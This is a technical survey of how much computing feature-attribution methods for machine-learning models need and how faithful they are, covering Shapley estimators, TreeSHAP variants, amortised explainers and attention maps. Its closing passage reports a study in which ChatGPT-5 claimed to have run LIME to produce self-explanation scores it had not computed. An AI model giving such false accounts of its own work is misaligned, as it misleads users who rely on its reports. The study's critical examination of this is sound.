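1. Run the model on m subsets, in complementary pairs.
2. Fit a boosted tree ensemble to the results and use it to find the strongest interactions that involve an odd number of features.
3. Run a regression with only those interactions and the single features, using one term for every ten subsets.

With 2,000 subsets and 20 features, the regression has 20 single-feature terms and 180 interactions. With fewer than ten subsets per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the tree ensemble's Shapley values.

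Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared the methods at about 100 subsets per feature, averaging across 30 predictions for each model. The table shows the mean squared error of permutation sampling divided by that of each method, so higher is better. PolySHAP includes groups of up to three features and has no result for the larger models.

| What the model predicts | Features | Subsets | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP | OddSHAP |
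|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 1,440 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Image class (neural network) | 16 | 1,705 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| House prices (trees) | 15 | 1,722 | 16 | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| Breast cancer (trees) | 30 | 2,281 | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| Synthetic, independent features (trees) | 60 | 5,521 | 5 | – | 81 |
| Synthetic, correlated features (trees) | 60 | 5,521 | 6 | – | 23 |
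| Health survey (trees) | 79 | 5,864 | 6 | – | 60 |
| Crime rates (trees) | 101 | 11,126 | 4 | – | 21 |

An 81-fold reduction in squared error means an error nine times smaller, and permutation sampling would need about 81 times as many model calls to match it. These large gains require no extra model calls, but the biggest are on tree ensembles, where OddSHAP has an advantage because it uses a tree ensemble of its own to search for interactions. Exact algorithms also make sampling unnecessary for tree ensembles, so the results on neural networks are a better guide to what a user would gain in practice. On the two neural networks, OddSHAP's squared error was only 1.7 and 2.7 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's. RegressionMSR, which fits trees and then corrects for what they miss, did slightly better than OddSHAP on both.

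Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that each of these methods openly or implicitly approximates the model with a simpler function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Random sampling only has to estimate what the approximation misses. For large samples, the mean squared error is the variance of that weighted remainder divided by m. If a better approximation removes 96% of the variance, the explainer reaches the same accuracy with a twenty-fifth of the calls. Halving the root-mean-square error from there still takes four times as many calls.

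This pattern has two exceptions. OddSHAP adds terms as the budget grows, so its error can fall faster than the square-root law predicts while the new terms capture real interactions. And when m approaches 2ᵈ, an explainer that never repeats a subset approaches the exact answer, as Leverage SHAP and the library's KernelSHAP do on the smallest datasets.

Fitting the richer versions also takes computing time. With m subsets and d′ terms, solving the regression takes roughly m × d′² operations. For 20 features and 2,000 subsets, that is 0.8 million operations for a fit with single features only and 3.6 billion for PolySHAP with groups of three. The larger fit might take a laptop about a second, which is noticeable if a credit model finishes the 2,000 calls in two seconds but trivial if a language model needs 33 minutes for them. When Fumagalli, Witter and Musco timed PolySHAP on an image classifier,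 the model calls took nearly all the time.

OddSHAP's regression becomes slow at large budgets. Its number of terms grows with the number of subsets, m, so ten times as many subsets mean about 1,000 times as much work. Above 10,000 subsets, this step accounted for almost all of OddSHAP's own running time. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for budgets that large. Too many terms also made the estimates worse, because the regression began to fit noise.

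### Steps in integrated gradients and samples in LIME

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling, and its error usually shrinks faster than that of permutation sampling. Take the earlier applicant with six missed payments, whose default score rises by 0.1 for each missed payment up to three. The exact attribution is 0.3. With five steps, the method computes the slope at 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 missed payments. Two of the slopes are 0.1 and the others are zero, so the average is 0.04, and multiplying it by the six missed payments gives an attribution of 0.24. With 51 steps the attribution is 0.294, and with 501 it is 0.2994. For any odd number of steps s, the error in this example is exactly 0.3/s. Ten times as many steps therefore cut the error to a tenth, whereas permutation sampling would need 100 times as many orders. On smooth functions, the error of standard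 integration rules such as the midpoint rule falls even faster, as 1/s².

Integrated gradients also allows a check on accuracy, because its exact attributions add up to a total that takes at most two forward passes to compute. The difference between this total and the sum of the approximate attributions is called the completeness gap. In this example, the gap is 2% of the total at 51 steps, close to Captum's default of 50. Over the commonly recommended range of 20 to 300 steps, it falls from roughly 5% to 0.3%. In a network whose output has no sudden jumps, a large gap means that more steps are needed. A small gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, because an error of +0.05 on one feature and −0.05 on another cancel out in the sum. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual scores would reveal such errors.

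LIME has no such check, because its coefficients don't have to add up to anything. But the user can run LIME again with new random samples and see how much the coefficients change. Covert and Lee mention earlier work that found high variance in LIME when it uses too few samples. LIME's coefficients come from a regression on random samples, so this variation should follow the square-root law. Increasing the samples from 1,000 to 5,000, the two "default" settings mentioned earlier, would cut it by a factor of about 2.2. A coefficient that varies by 0.05 between runs at 1,000 samples would vary by about 0.022 at 5,000, and reaching 0.005 would take 100,000 samples.

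LIME's weights make this somewhat worse. If half the altered inputs have a weight of 0.91 and the other half 0.11, as at distances 1 and 5 in the earlier example, 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 620 equally weighted ones. A narrower neighbourhood lowers that equivalent number further. Adding samples brings the coefficients closer to the best linear fit for the chosen neighbourhood, but doesn't test whether that neighbourhood was a sensible choice.

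### Deciding when to stop

Most software uses a fixed number of samples, so it takes more than it needs for easy predictions and too few for hard ones. The alternative is to estimate the error while the explainer runs and stop when the error is small enough.

Covert and Lee's rule stops when the largest standard error among the features falls below a fraction t of the distance between the highest and lowest Shapley estimates. They suggest t = 0.01. The same quantities give a forecast of the total number of samples required:

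$$\hat{N} = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\hat{\phi}_{\max} - \hat{\phi}_{\min}}\right)^2$$

Here σ_max is the largest standard deviation per sample. Covert and Lee wrote the rule for KernelSHAP, but it also works for permutation sampling. In the bank's example σ is 0.2. If the estimates range over 2.0, the forecast is 100 orders, or 2,001 calls. If they range over only 0.2, it is 10,000 orders, or about 200,000 calls. The bank can use a short pilot run to forecast whether an explanation will take seconds or minutes. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high but became more accurate as samples accumulated.

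The original KernelSHAP has no simple formula for its standard error, so Covert and Lee compute separate estimates from small batches of the samples, measure how much they vary, and scale that variance down to match the full sample size. This adds almost nothing to the running time and produces confidence intervals to report with the explanation.

Some researchers use a more informal rule. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) describes sampling random orders until a plot of the changes between checkpoints "visibly flattens out". But a running average settles faster than its error shrinks. With σ at 0.2, going from 400 orders to 410 typically moves the estimate by about 0.0016, while its standard error is still 0.01. The plot looks flat even though the typical error is about six times the change it shows. An explainer that records each order's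 contributions can compute the standard error from the same data, so there is little reason to judge by eye.

Covert and Lee's rule has weaknesses too. If the pilot run missed the effect of the feature that matters in only 2% of orders, the rule would stop early, so it is sensible to set a minimum number of samples. The rule also depends on the full range of scores, which may have little to do with the decision. For a notice with four reasons, a better rule would stop once the gap between the fourth and fifth estimates is several times its standard error.

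*SkillShapley* (2026) goes further in this direction. It values the individual steps in instructions for language model agents, and it takes more samples where the estimates are uncertain or vary a lot. It stops when a normalised standard error shows that more runs would barely reduce the uncertainty. The paper describes these values as biased when little computing is used, because the method aims to recover the steps' ranking. A bank could use such a method to choose its four reasons, but it shouldn't report the scores as Shapley values.

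## Can the same explanation be had for less?

For ensembles of decision trees, an explainer that works directly on the trees' structure computes exact Shapley values in less time than KernelSHAP takes to estimate them. Neural networks have no such shortcut. Training a second network to predict the explanations, or using a simpler model for part of the calculation, reduces the computation, but both methods usually make the explanation less accurate or change what it measures.

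### Reading the trees instead of querying them

A decision tree takes an applicant through a series of yes/no splits, such as whether she has more than three recent inquiries, until she reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) notes that the ensemble's Shapley values are also the sums of each tree's Shapley values. Each tree's values are in turn sums over its leaves, so an explainer can work out each leaf's effect separately.

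A leaf might add 0.6 to the log-odds of applicants with a credit history under three years, more than three recent inquiries and fewer than two missed payments. The declined applicant has a short history, many inquiries and four missed payments. The reference applicant has a long history, few inquiries and no missed payments. As the features switch one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, the leaf applies only after history and inquiries have switched and before missed payments have. This happens only when missed payments switch last of the three, as they do in a third of all orders. In those orders, history and inquiries are equally likely to switch later and add the 0.6, which missed payments then remove. Averaged over all orders, the leaf contributes 0.1 to history, 0.1 to inquiries and −0.2 to missed payments. It contributes nothing to the bank's other 17 features,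 and the calculation takes no model calls.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the general formula. If a leaf with value w applies only when p particular features have switched and q others have not, its contribution to feature i is

$$\phi_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{w}{p\binom{p+q}{p}} & \text{if } i \text{ must have switched} \\[2ex] \dfrac{-w}{q\binom{p+q}{q}} & \text{if } i \text{ must not have switched} \end{cases}$$

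and zero for every other feature.

The original TreeSHAP algorithm, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), handles a split on a missing feature by following both branches and weighting each by the share of training data that went that way. Doing this separately for every subset of M features would take about T·L·2ᴹ steps for T trees with L leaves each. TreeSHAP gets the same result in about T·L·D² steps, where D is the depth of the trees, by going down each tree once and tracking what proportion of all subsets reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size.

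If the bank's model has 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of six, the subset-by-subset calculation takes about 6.7 billion steps and TreeSHAP about 230,000. One ordinary prediction takes 600 comparisons, so KernelSHAP's 2,088 calls take about 1.25 million and return only an estimate. These counts ignore constant factors, but the gaps are also large in practice. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 333 features that predicts the progress of kidney disease. It calculates that precise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the ordinary scores and over three years for interaction values, which score pairs of features.

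Another method for trees takes even less computation but loses accuracy. It follows only the applicant's path through the tree and scores each feature by the change in expected output at its split. Suppose a tree returns 1 if an applicant has two flags and 0 otherwise, and half of all applicants have each flag, independently. For an applicant with both flags, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at the first split and to 1 at the second. The path method scores the flags at 0.25 and 0.5, although they affect the output equally. TreeSHAP gives both 0.375. Lundberg and colleagues explain that the path method uses only one order of the features, so a feature's score depends on how far its split is from the root.

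### Faster versions, and which exact answer they compute

TreeSHAP has two versions, which compute different quantities. The path-dependent version estimates the effect of missing features from the training data that passed through each branch. The background version fills in missing features from a set of reference records, as KernelSHAP does. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

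Until recently the background version took far more computing, because the SHAP library compares every record to be explained with every background record. On a fraud dataset with 472,432 transactions to explain and 118,108 background records, Nadel and Wettenstein measured 151 seconds for the library's path-dependent version and estimated ten days for the background version. They also report that the library uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset, without warning the user. Someone who supplies 10,000 reference applicants may therefore get values that are exact for the first 100 applicants rather than for all 10,000.

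Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, avoids comparing every applicant with every background record. A leaf at depth six has six splits above it, and a background record affects the result only through which of those splits it would pass. This gives 64 possible patterns. WOODELF counts the background records that match each pattern, and from then on it uses only the counts. It computes the answers for each pattern once and looks them up for every applicant. The table shows the time to explain about three million network connections against almost five million background records, with 127 features and 100 trees.

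| Algorithm | Year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | 2020 | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP, on a graphics processor | 2022 | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 2023 | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF | 2025 | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a graphics processor | 2025 | 16 seconds |

A total of 162 seconds works out to about 54 microseconds per explanation. On the fraud data, WOODELF took 6 seconds for the path-dependent version and 12 for the background version, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to prefer the path-dependent one. WOODELF's inventors ran these benchmarks themselves, but only the speed is open to question, because the algorithms compute the same values.

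WOODELF's preparation time grows as 3ᴰ, where D is the tree depth, so it is slow for deep trees. Nadel and Wettenstein also say that older programs may beat it on small datasets. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the growth to roughly 2ᴰ. At depth 12, the new version took under two minutes on the fraud data, compared with 58 minutes for the old one. On a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory, it handled trees up to depth 21, while the old version ran out of memory beyond depth 15. The improvement for deep trees matters in practice. The paper cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

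Some speedups introduce a different kind of error. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of depth from the running time of the path-dependent version, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is numerically unstable, meaning small rounding errors can grow during the calculation.

### Models without a shortcut

TreeSHAP works because a tree shows explicitly which features determine each leaf. A neural network mixes its inputs in every layer, and there are mathematical reasons to think no algorithm will overcome this in general.

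Suppose all 20 of the bank's facts are yes/no, and an explainer fills in each missing one by flipping a coin. The exact Shapley values then add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over all 1,048,576 possible applicants. A fast way to compute the values would therefore also be a fast way to compute that average. If the model returns 1 for "decline" and 0 for "approve", multiplying the average by 1,048,576 gives the number of possible applicants it declines. Counting problems like this are #P-hard for neural networks. A fast method for one of them could also be used to quickly count the solutions to any logical formula, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

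*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2020) showed that the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends on the assumed distribution of the data as well as on the model. For some distributions, exact values are intractable even for linear and logistic regression. They are also #P-hard to compute if missing features must follow the empirical distribution, meaning the actual records in a dataset with all their correlations. The paper adds that no change to TreeSHAP would let it compute those values exactly for decision trees in polynomial time. TreeSHAP is therefore exact for its own two target quantities but not for every definition of a Shapley value.

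Later work gives more detail on when exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) mentions a proof that computing them is NP-hard even for decision trees if the data follow a naive Bayes model, in which features are independent within each class. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) presents an exact algorithm for tensor networks, a broader family of models than earlier exact methods could handle. It also identifies width, roughly the number of units per layer, as the main obstacle for binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) works on provable bounds for a neural network's exact Shapley values.

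These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case. Exact calculation is still possible for networks with few inputs, and sampling still works for larger ones. But a bank that explains a million of a neural network's decisions each year would have to run the sampling a million times.

### Training a network to predict explanations

An amortised explainer moves most of that computing into a one-off training run. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network that takes an input and returns all its Shapley values in a single pass. The obvious way to train one would be to show it many correct answers, but computing those is the expensive part. FastSHAP gets around this by using the regression behind KernelSHAP as its training objective:

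$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

θ represents the network's parameters, x is an input, y is the output to explain, and S is a random subset of features drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input, while FastSHAP fits one network to all inputs.

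Each training step draws an applicant and a subset of features, such as credit history and inquiries. Suppose switching these two raises the applicant's log-odds by 2.6, while the network's scores for them add up to 2.4. The step then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, which is 0.04. Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network that minimises this loss outputs the exact Shapley values, provided its scores are made to add up to the right total. They meet that condition by spreading any shortfall equally over the features, which they prove brings the scores closer to the exact values.

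No real network reaches the minimum. On three tabular datasets, one pass of FastSHAP was as accurate as KernelSHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 model calls. This comparison slightly overstates FastSHAP's advantage, because there are better sampling methods than KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling needed only 200 to 500 calls for the same accuracy when it paired each random order with its reverse. One pass of a trained FastSHAP network is thus as accurate as a few hundred well-chosen calls. Running it again doesn't improve accuracy, because it returns the same scores every time.

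### When the training pays off

The training pays for itself once the time saved on explanations exceeds the time spent on training:

$$n = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time per explanation, alternative} - \text{time per explanation, FastSHAP}}$$

Jethani and colleagues ran all their timings on one graphics processor, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training took 693.57 minutes. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes, compared with 453.69 for KernelSHAP. This saves 0.45365 minutes per image, so the training time is recovered after 693.57 / 0.45365, or about 1,530 images. Grad-CAM took only 0.38 minutes per 1,000 images, so recovering the training time relative to Grad-CAM takes about two million images. The table also includes other methods and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs on which training took 146.49 minutes.

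| Alternative | Minutes per 1,000 images (CIFAR-10) | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 453.69 | 1,530 | 130 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 460.10, plus 362.03 once | 720 | 130 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 800,000 | 170,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 2,040,000 | 560,000 |

The fairest comparison for FastSHAP is KernelSHAP with a surrogate, a separately trained copy of the model that accepts images with missing parts. FastSHAP uses a surrogate too, so both methods estimate the same quantity, whereas plain KernelSHAP replaced missing parts with zeros. Because KernelSHAP's surrogate also takes time to train, FastSHAP catches up in total time after 720 CIFAR-10 images instead of 1,530.

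Faster hardware would shorten both the training and the explanations, so the break-even points may have changed less since 2021 than the timings. Retraining the explained model matters more, because a bank that replaces its credit model every quarter must also train a new explainer each time, and only the explanations it produces in those three months count towards the break-even point.

The comparison with Grad-CAM assumes that the two explanations are equally good. Jethani and colleagues checked this with deletion and insertion tests, scored by how often the model's predicted class stayed the same. For deletion, where lower is better, FastSHAP scored 0.42 against Grad-CAM's 0.52 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.51 against 0.52 on Imagenette. For insertion, where higher is better, FastSHAP scored 0.78 against 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 against 0.74 on Imagenette.

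KernelSHAP with a surrogate did better than FastSHAP on insertion (0.86 against 0.82) but worse on deletion (0.54 against 0.61), so amortisation reduced accuracy on only one of the two tests. All of this evidence comes from FastSHAP's inventors.

### How amortised explainers fail

Jethani and colleagues found that training with a single random subset per step makes the gradients so noisy that the explainer may learn poorly. They reduce the noise by averaging over many inputs, using 32 to 64 subsets for each tabular input, and pairing every subset with its complement. Without these measures, a user could end up with a fast explainer that returns bad scores.

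Unusual inputs are more worrying, because the user can't tell from the output that the explanation may be wrong. The training loss is an average over typical inputs. If one applicant in 10,000 has a foreign credit history that the bank's model treats differently, errors in explaining those applicants' results barely affect the loss. A sampling explainer has a standard error that may rise for a difficult case, while the trained network returns one set of scores with no measure of uncertainty.

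The published tests offer limited reassurance. FastSHAP still beat most of the alternatives when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette images, but it was tested on other images from the same collection. The result shows that FastSHAP generalises to similar inputs, but it is weak evidence about inputs unlike any in the training data. As with integrated gradients, the completeness gap is a partial check if the user computes it from the network's scores before any correction. This takes only one or two extra model calls.

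### Training on cheap, noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use a simpler recipe. They run an ordinary sampling explainer briefly on each input and train a network to predict its rough results. This works if the estimates are unbiased. If four nearly identical applicants have a true score of 1.0 and the rough estimates are 0.7, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, the prediction with the smallest squared error for all four is their average, 1.0. More formally, with a(x) as the exact explanation, ã(x) as the rough one and a_θ(x) as the network's prediction,

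$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_\theta(x) - \tilde{a}(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a_\theta(x) - a(x)\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the error against rough estimates also minimises it against exact ones, although noisier estimates slow training.

Covert and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, with each image divided into 196 patches. Their reference was KernelSHAP run with a million subsets per image. The network's predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets, even though it learned from estimates that used about a tenth as many subsets.

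They also compared the two approaches using the same total amount of computing. KernelSHAP's default for 196 features is 2,440 subsets per image. The amortised version used 2,257 subsets per image and used the computing this saved, about 7.5% of the total, to train for up to 50 passes through all the training images. It had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images.

FastSHAP's 694 minutes of training include running the model being explained, whereas the 7.5% for stochastic amortisation leaves out the runs used to produce its estimates beforehand. When Covert and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computing, they reached similar accuracy. The practical advantage of stochastic amortisation is that it can reuse existing explanations. A bank that already has KernelSHAP explanations for 10,000 past applicants can train a network on them with little extra computing,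 and get more accurate scores for those applicants as well as a fast explainer for new ones.

The method fails when the estimates are biased, because the network learns the bias. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, which produced poor results. Training can also fail when the estimates are very noisy, and there is no good way to know in advance how much computing the estimates need for a given accuracy. Amortising LIME was harder than amortising Shapley values because the scale of LIME's scores varies from input to input, though the network still improved on the rough estimates.

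### Fitting one simple model to everything

*Rule of Thumb* goes further and drops the Shapley value as a target. Its method fits a single additive surrogate model to predictions that the AI system has already made:

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

C(x) is the system's output, J is any subset of the features, G is the best guess with no information, and F turns the sum into a probability if the system is a classifier. Training hides features at random so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from whichever features remain. The attribution for feature j is f_j(x_j), and computing it requires no further calls to the system.

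The paper reports timings for a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. On a computer without a graphics processor, Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds to produce its first explanation, nearly all of it spent fitting the surrogate, and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each later one. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case, but its times varied so much that its seven quickest explanations together took about as long as all 101 from Rule of Thumb. Rule of Thumb therefore makes up for its fitting time after one typical case, or about seven quick ones.

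The drawback is that the scores measure how much a feature's value helps to predict the output, not how much the system relies on it. If the bank's model ignores postcodes but its decisions correlate with them, a postcode can receive a high score. The paper presents this as a strength, because an auditor can check whether decisions are linked to facts such as race that were never inputs. It would be a serious fault in a denial notice, which could cite the applicant's postcode as a reason even though the model never used it.

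The formula also ignores interactions between features, so in tabular data every applicant with five inquiries gets the same score for inquiries, regardless of what else is in their file. These differences can reverse an explanation. For one patient in the paper's diabetes example, age lowers the predicted risk under Rule of Thumb but raises it under SHAP.

The paper's main evidence of quality is agreement with law students who marked the important passages in the court cases. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.47. SHAP scored 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. The paper acknowledges that this agreement doesn't measure whether the explanations are better. A model might have based its prediction on passages that no lawyer would mark.

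In one setting, Rule of Thumb, which needs less computation than SHAP and LIME, was clearly more accurate. The test used models that discriminate by race or gender on real records but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate. In ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the discriminatory feature first in at least 89% of cases, while SHAP and LIME exceeded 5% only once. Rule of Thumb uses only real records, so the models' behavior on artificial inputs doesn't affect it. All of these results come from the method's inventors.

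### Letting a small model choose what to test

Another way to cut the cost is to explain a cheaper imitation of the model, but the explanation may describe only the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* gives an example with two imitations of Amazon's product rankings. Both were right 69% of the time, yet SHAP ranked the features differently for each.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, therefore use a small language model only to decide which parts of a long text deserve attention. Their example is a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. Ordinary LIME would have to estimate thousands of coefficients, one per word, and 1,000 samples are too few for that. Focus-LIME works as follows:

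1. Divide the contract into paragraphs and run LIME on the small model to score them.
2. Keep the highest-scoring paragraphs, divide them into sentences and score those.
3. Repeat until the remaining text is short enough.
4. Run LIME on the large model, removing words at random from the remaining text only and leaving the rest of the contract in place.

Liu and colleagues checked this with a deletion test, which measures the average drop in the probability of the model's answer as the 100 top-ranked words are removed. On legal contracts, with GPT-4o as the large model, Focus-LIME scored 0.481, and a version without the small model, in which the large model apparently did its own narrowing, scored 0.489. With DeepSeek V3, the scores were 0.524 and 0.535. Using the small model therefore lowered the score by about 2% on contracts, and results on scientific papers were similarly close.

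The comparison with other methods is less convincing. Ordinary LIME scored exactly 0 in every test, and so did explanations taken entirely from the small model. Removing 100 words from a contract, even badly chosen ones, would normally change the output at least slightly, so those baselines may not have been working properly.

Liu and colleagues also claim that Focus-LIME needs notably fewer queries to the large model, but give no counts. Some saving is certain, because the small model does the narrowing. But each query in the last step contains nearly the whole contract. At roughly 8,000 tokens per query, the large model would have to process eight million tokens to explain one output with 1,000 samples. And if the small model discards a clause that the large model relied on, the last step never tests that clause, so the explanation omits it however many samples the user runs.

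## Do more expensive methods explain predictions more faithfully?

Methods that use more computation are more faithful only up to a point. In recent comparisons, explainers that ran the model a few dozen times were usually more faithful than explainers that needed almost no computation. Beyond that, extra computation often made no difference, and some of the methods that used the most were the least faithful.

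### Fidelity for the computing spent

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers on a model that forecasts weather and electricity transformer readings. The model's input is the last 96 time steps of each measurement, or channel, divided into patches of 12 steps. This gives 56 patches for the seven channels of transformer data and 168 for the 21 channels of weather data.

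Zheng and colleagues scored each explanation using the patches it ranked highest, between 14% and 20% of the total. They measured how far the forecast moved when they deleted those patches (comprehensiveness) and when they deleted all the others (sufficiency), each as a share of how far it moved when they deleted every patch. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so shares of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.7.

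For the hourly transformer data, the table lists each method's compute as its running time divided by the time of one forward pass. The figure for the last two methods is an estimate based on their 500 optimisation steps.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Transformer, hourly | Transformer, 15-minute | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation | None extra | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
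| Occlusion | 46 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, 32 steps | 91 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| TIMING | 148 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Dynamask | About 1,500 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | About 1,500 | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
| Random ranking | None | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |

Occlusion was the most faithful post hoc method (one that explains a finished model from outside) on both sets of transformer data. On the hourly data, it took half as much computation as integrated gradients and about a third as much as TIMING. TIMING is a version of integrated gradients that holds random stretches of the series at their real values, so that the intermediate inputs look more realistic. For each dataset, the table shows TIMING's best score from three settings. With its default settings, it scored 0.404, 0.450 and 0.771, which puts it below plain integrated gradients on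 both transformer sets.

Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, took only as much computing as 2.5 forward passes. Zheng and colleagues report that saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients and TIMING all scored 0.13 to 0.37 lower than the built-in explanation. Saliency must therefore have been about as faithful as integrated gradients on the hourly data, with less than 3% of the computing.

On the weather data, both gradient methods in the table beat occlusion. Occlusion also loses its speed advantage there, because it needs one model call per patch and the number of patches triples. At the same speed per call, its 168 calls would take as long as about 138 forward passes, compared with 91 for integrated gradients. Occlusion is therefore worth using when the input has a few dozen parts, but less so as that number grows.

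Dynamask and ExtremalMask are the most expensive methods in the table and the least faithful apart from random ranking. They search separately for the best small set of patches for each forecast. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a search can't recover what the model learned to rely on in training. A simpler possible reason is that both methods explained a softened copy of the model. The model switches each patch fully on or off, and gradients can't pass through a hard switch, so every gradient-based method in the comparison used the copy, while occlusion ran the real model. Part of occlusion's lead may come from this difference, which wouldn't exist for an ordinary neural network.

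The best-scoring explanation needs no extra computation because the forecaster chooses a few patches and computes its forecast from those, along with each channel's level, scale and usual daily pattern. Zheng and colleagues invented this forecaster and tested the post hoc methods on it. Only models built to provide this kind of explanation can do so.

### Explanations that cost almost nothing

Some explanations use values that the model already computes to make its prediction. For example, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, computes attention weights that determine how strongly each part of the picture feeds into later steps. Turning those weights into a heatmap takes hardly any extra computing.

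*AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention maps with several alternatives, including a new method also called AnswerMap. The method divides the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each row and column separately, and asks whether the thing in question appears there. It scores each cell by multiplying the probabilities of "yes" for its row and column, so a row with 0.9 and a column with 0.8 give a cell score of 0.72. Scoring all 64 cells takes 16 model calls, while occlusion takes 65 because it covers one cell at a time.

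The comparison uses two tests. In the agreement test, the model points to an object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks that spot above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test greys out the eight highest-ranked cells and counts how many of the model's correct answers change. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The deletion test used questions about text in photographs.

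| Method | Seconds per map | Agreement | Answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 0.07 | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.18 | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| AnswerMap | 0.41 | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 1.80 | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Random | – | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Attention scored below chance on agreement even though the researchers picked the best of the model's 36 layers. They attribute the low score to "sink" positions, parts of the image that attract attention whatever the question. Still, deleting the region that attention highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random region. On an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, attention's agreement score was 0.634. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, deleting the highlighted region changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for a random region.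 A user can't tell in advance which of these cases applies.

Weighting the attention by gradients took a tenth as long as occlusion and changed three-quarters as many answers. For someone with access to the weights of a small model, it probably offers the best balance of speed and faithfulness in the table. But it scales badly, and on a 30-billion-parameter model it took 1.35 seconds, slightly longer than AnswerMap's 1.25.

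Language models offer another nearly free explanation, since a user can ask for one in the same prompt as the task. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested these self-explanations on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed in two shops. They used ten datasets and three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave its answer, a score for every feature, and an edited version of the records that should reverse the answer. The post hoc alternatives produced the same kinds of explanation by changing the records and querying the model again.

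Teofili and colleagues tested the feature scores by removing growing shares of the top-ranked features, from 10% to 90%, and measuring how well the model still did the task. They report the area under the resulting performance curve, where lower is better. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while post hoc methods stayed below 0.1. Edits that changed whole fields, such as a title or a price, reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases when they came from self-explanations, and in 82% to 100% when they came from post hoc methods.

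Self-explanations also depended on the wording of the prompt. Teofili and colleagues measured how closely the feature rankings from three prompting styles correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. When they asked ChatGPT-5 how it had arrived at its scores, it usually described running LIME and included the formulas, although LIME requires many model calls. In some answers, it said the numbers were "illustrative placeholders".

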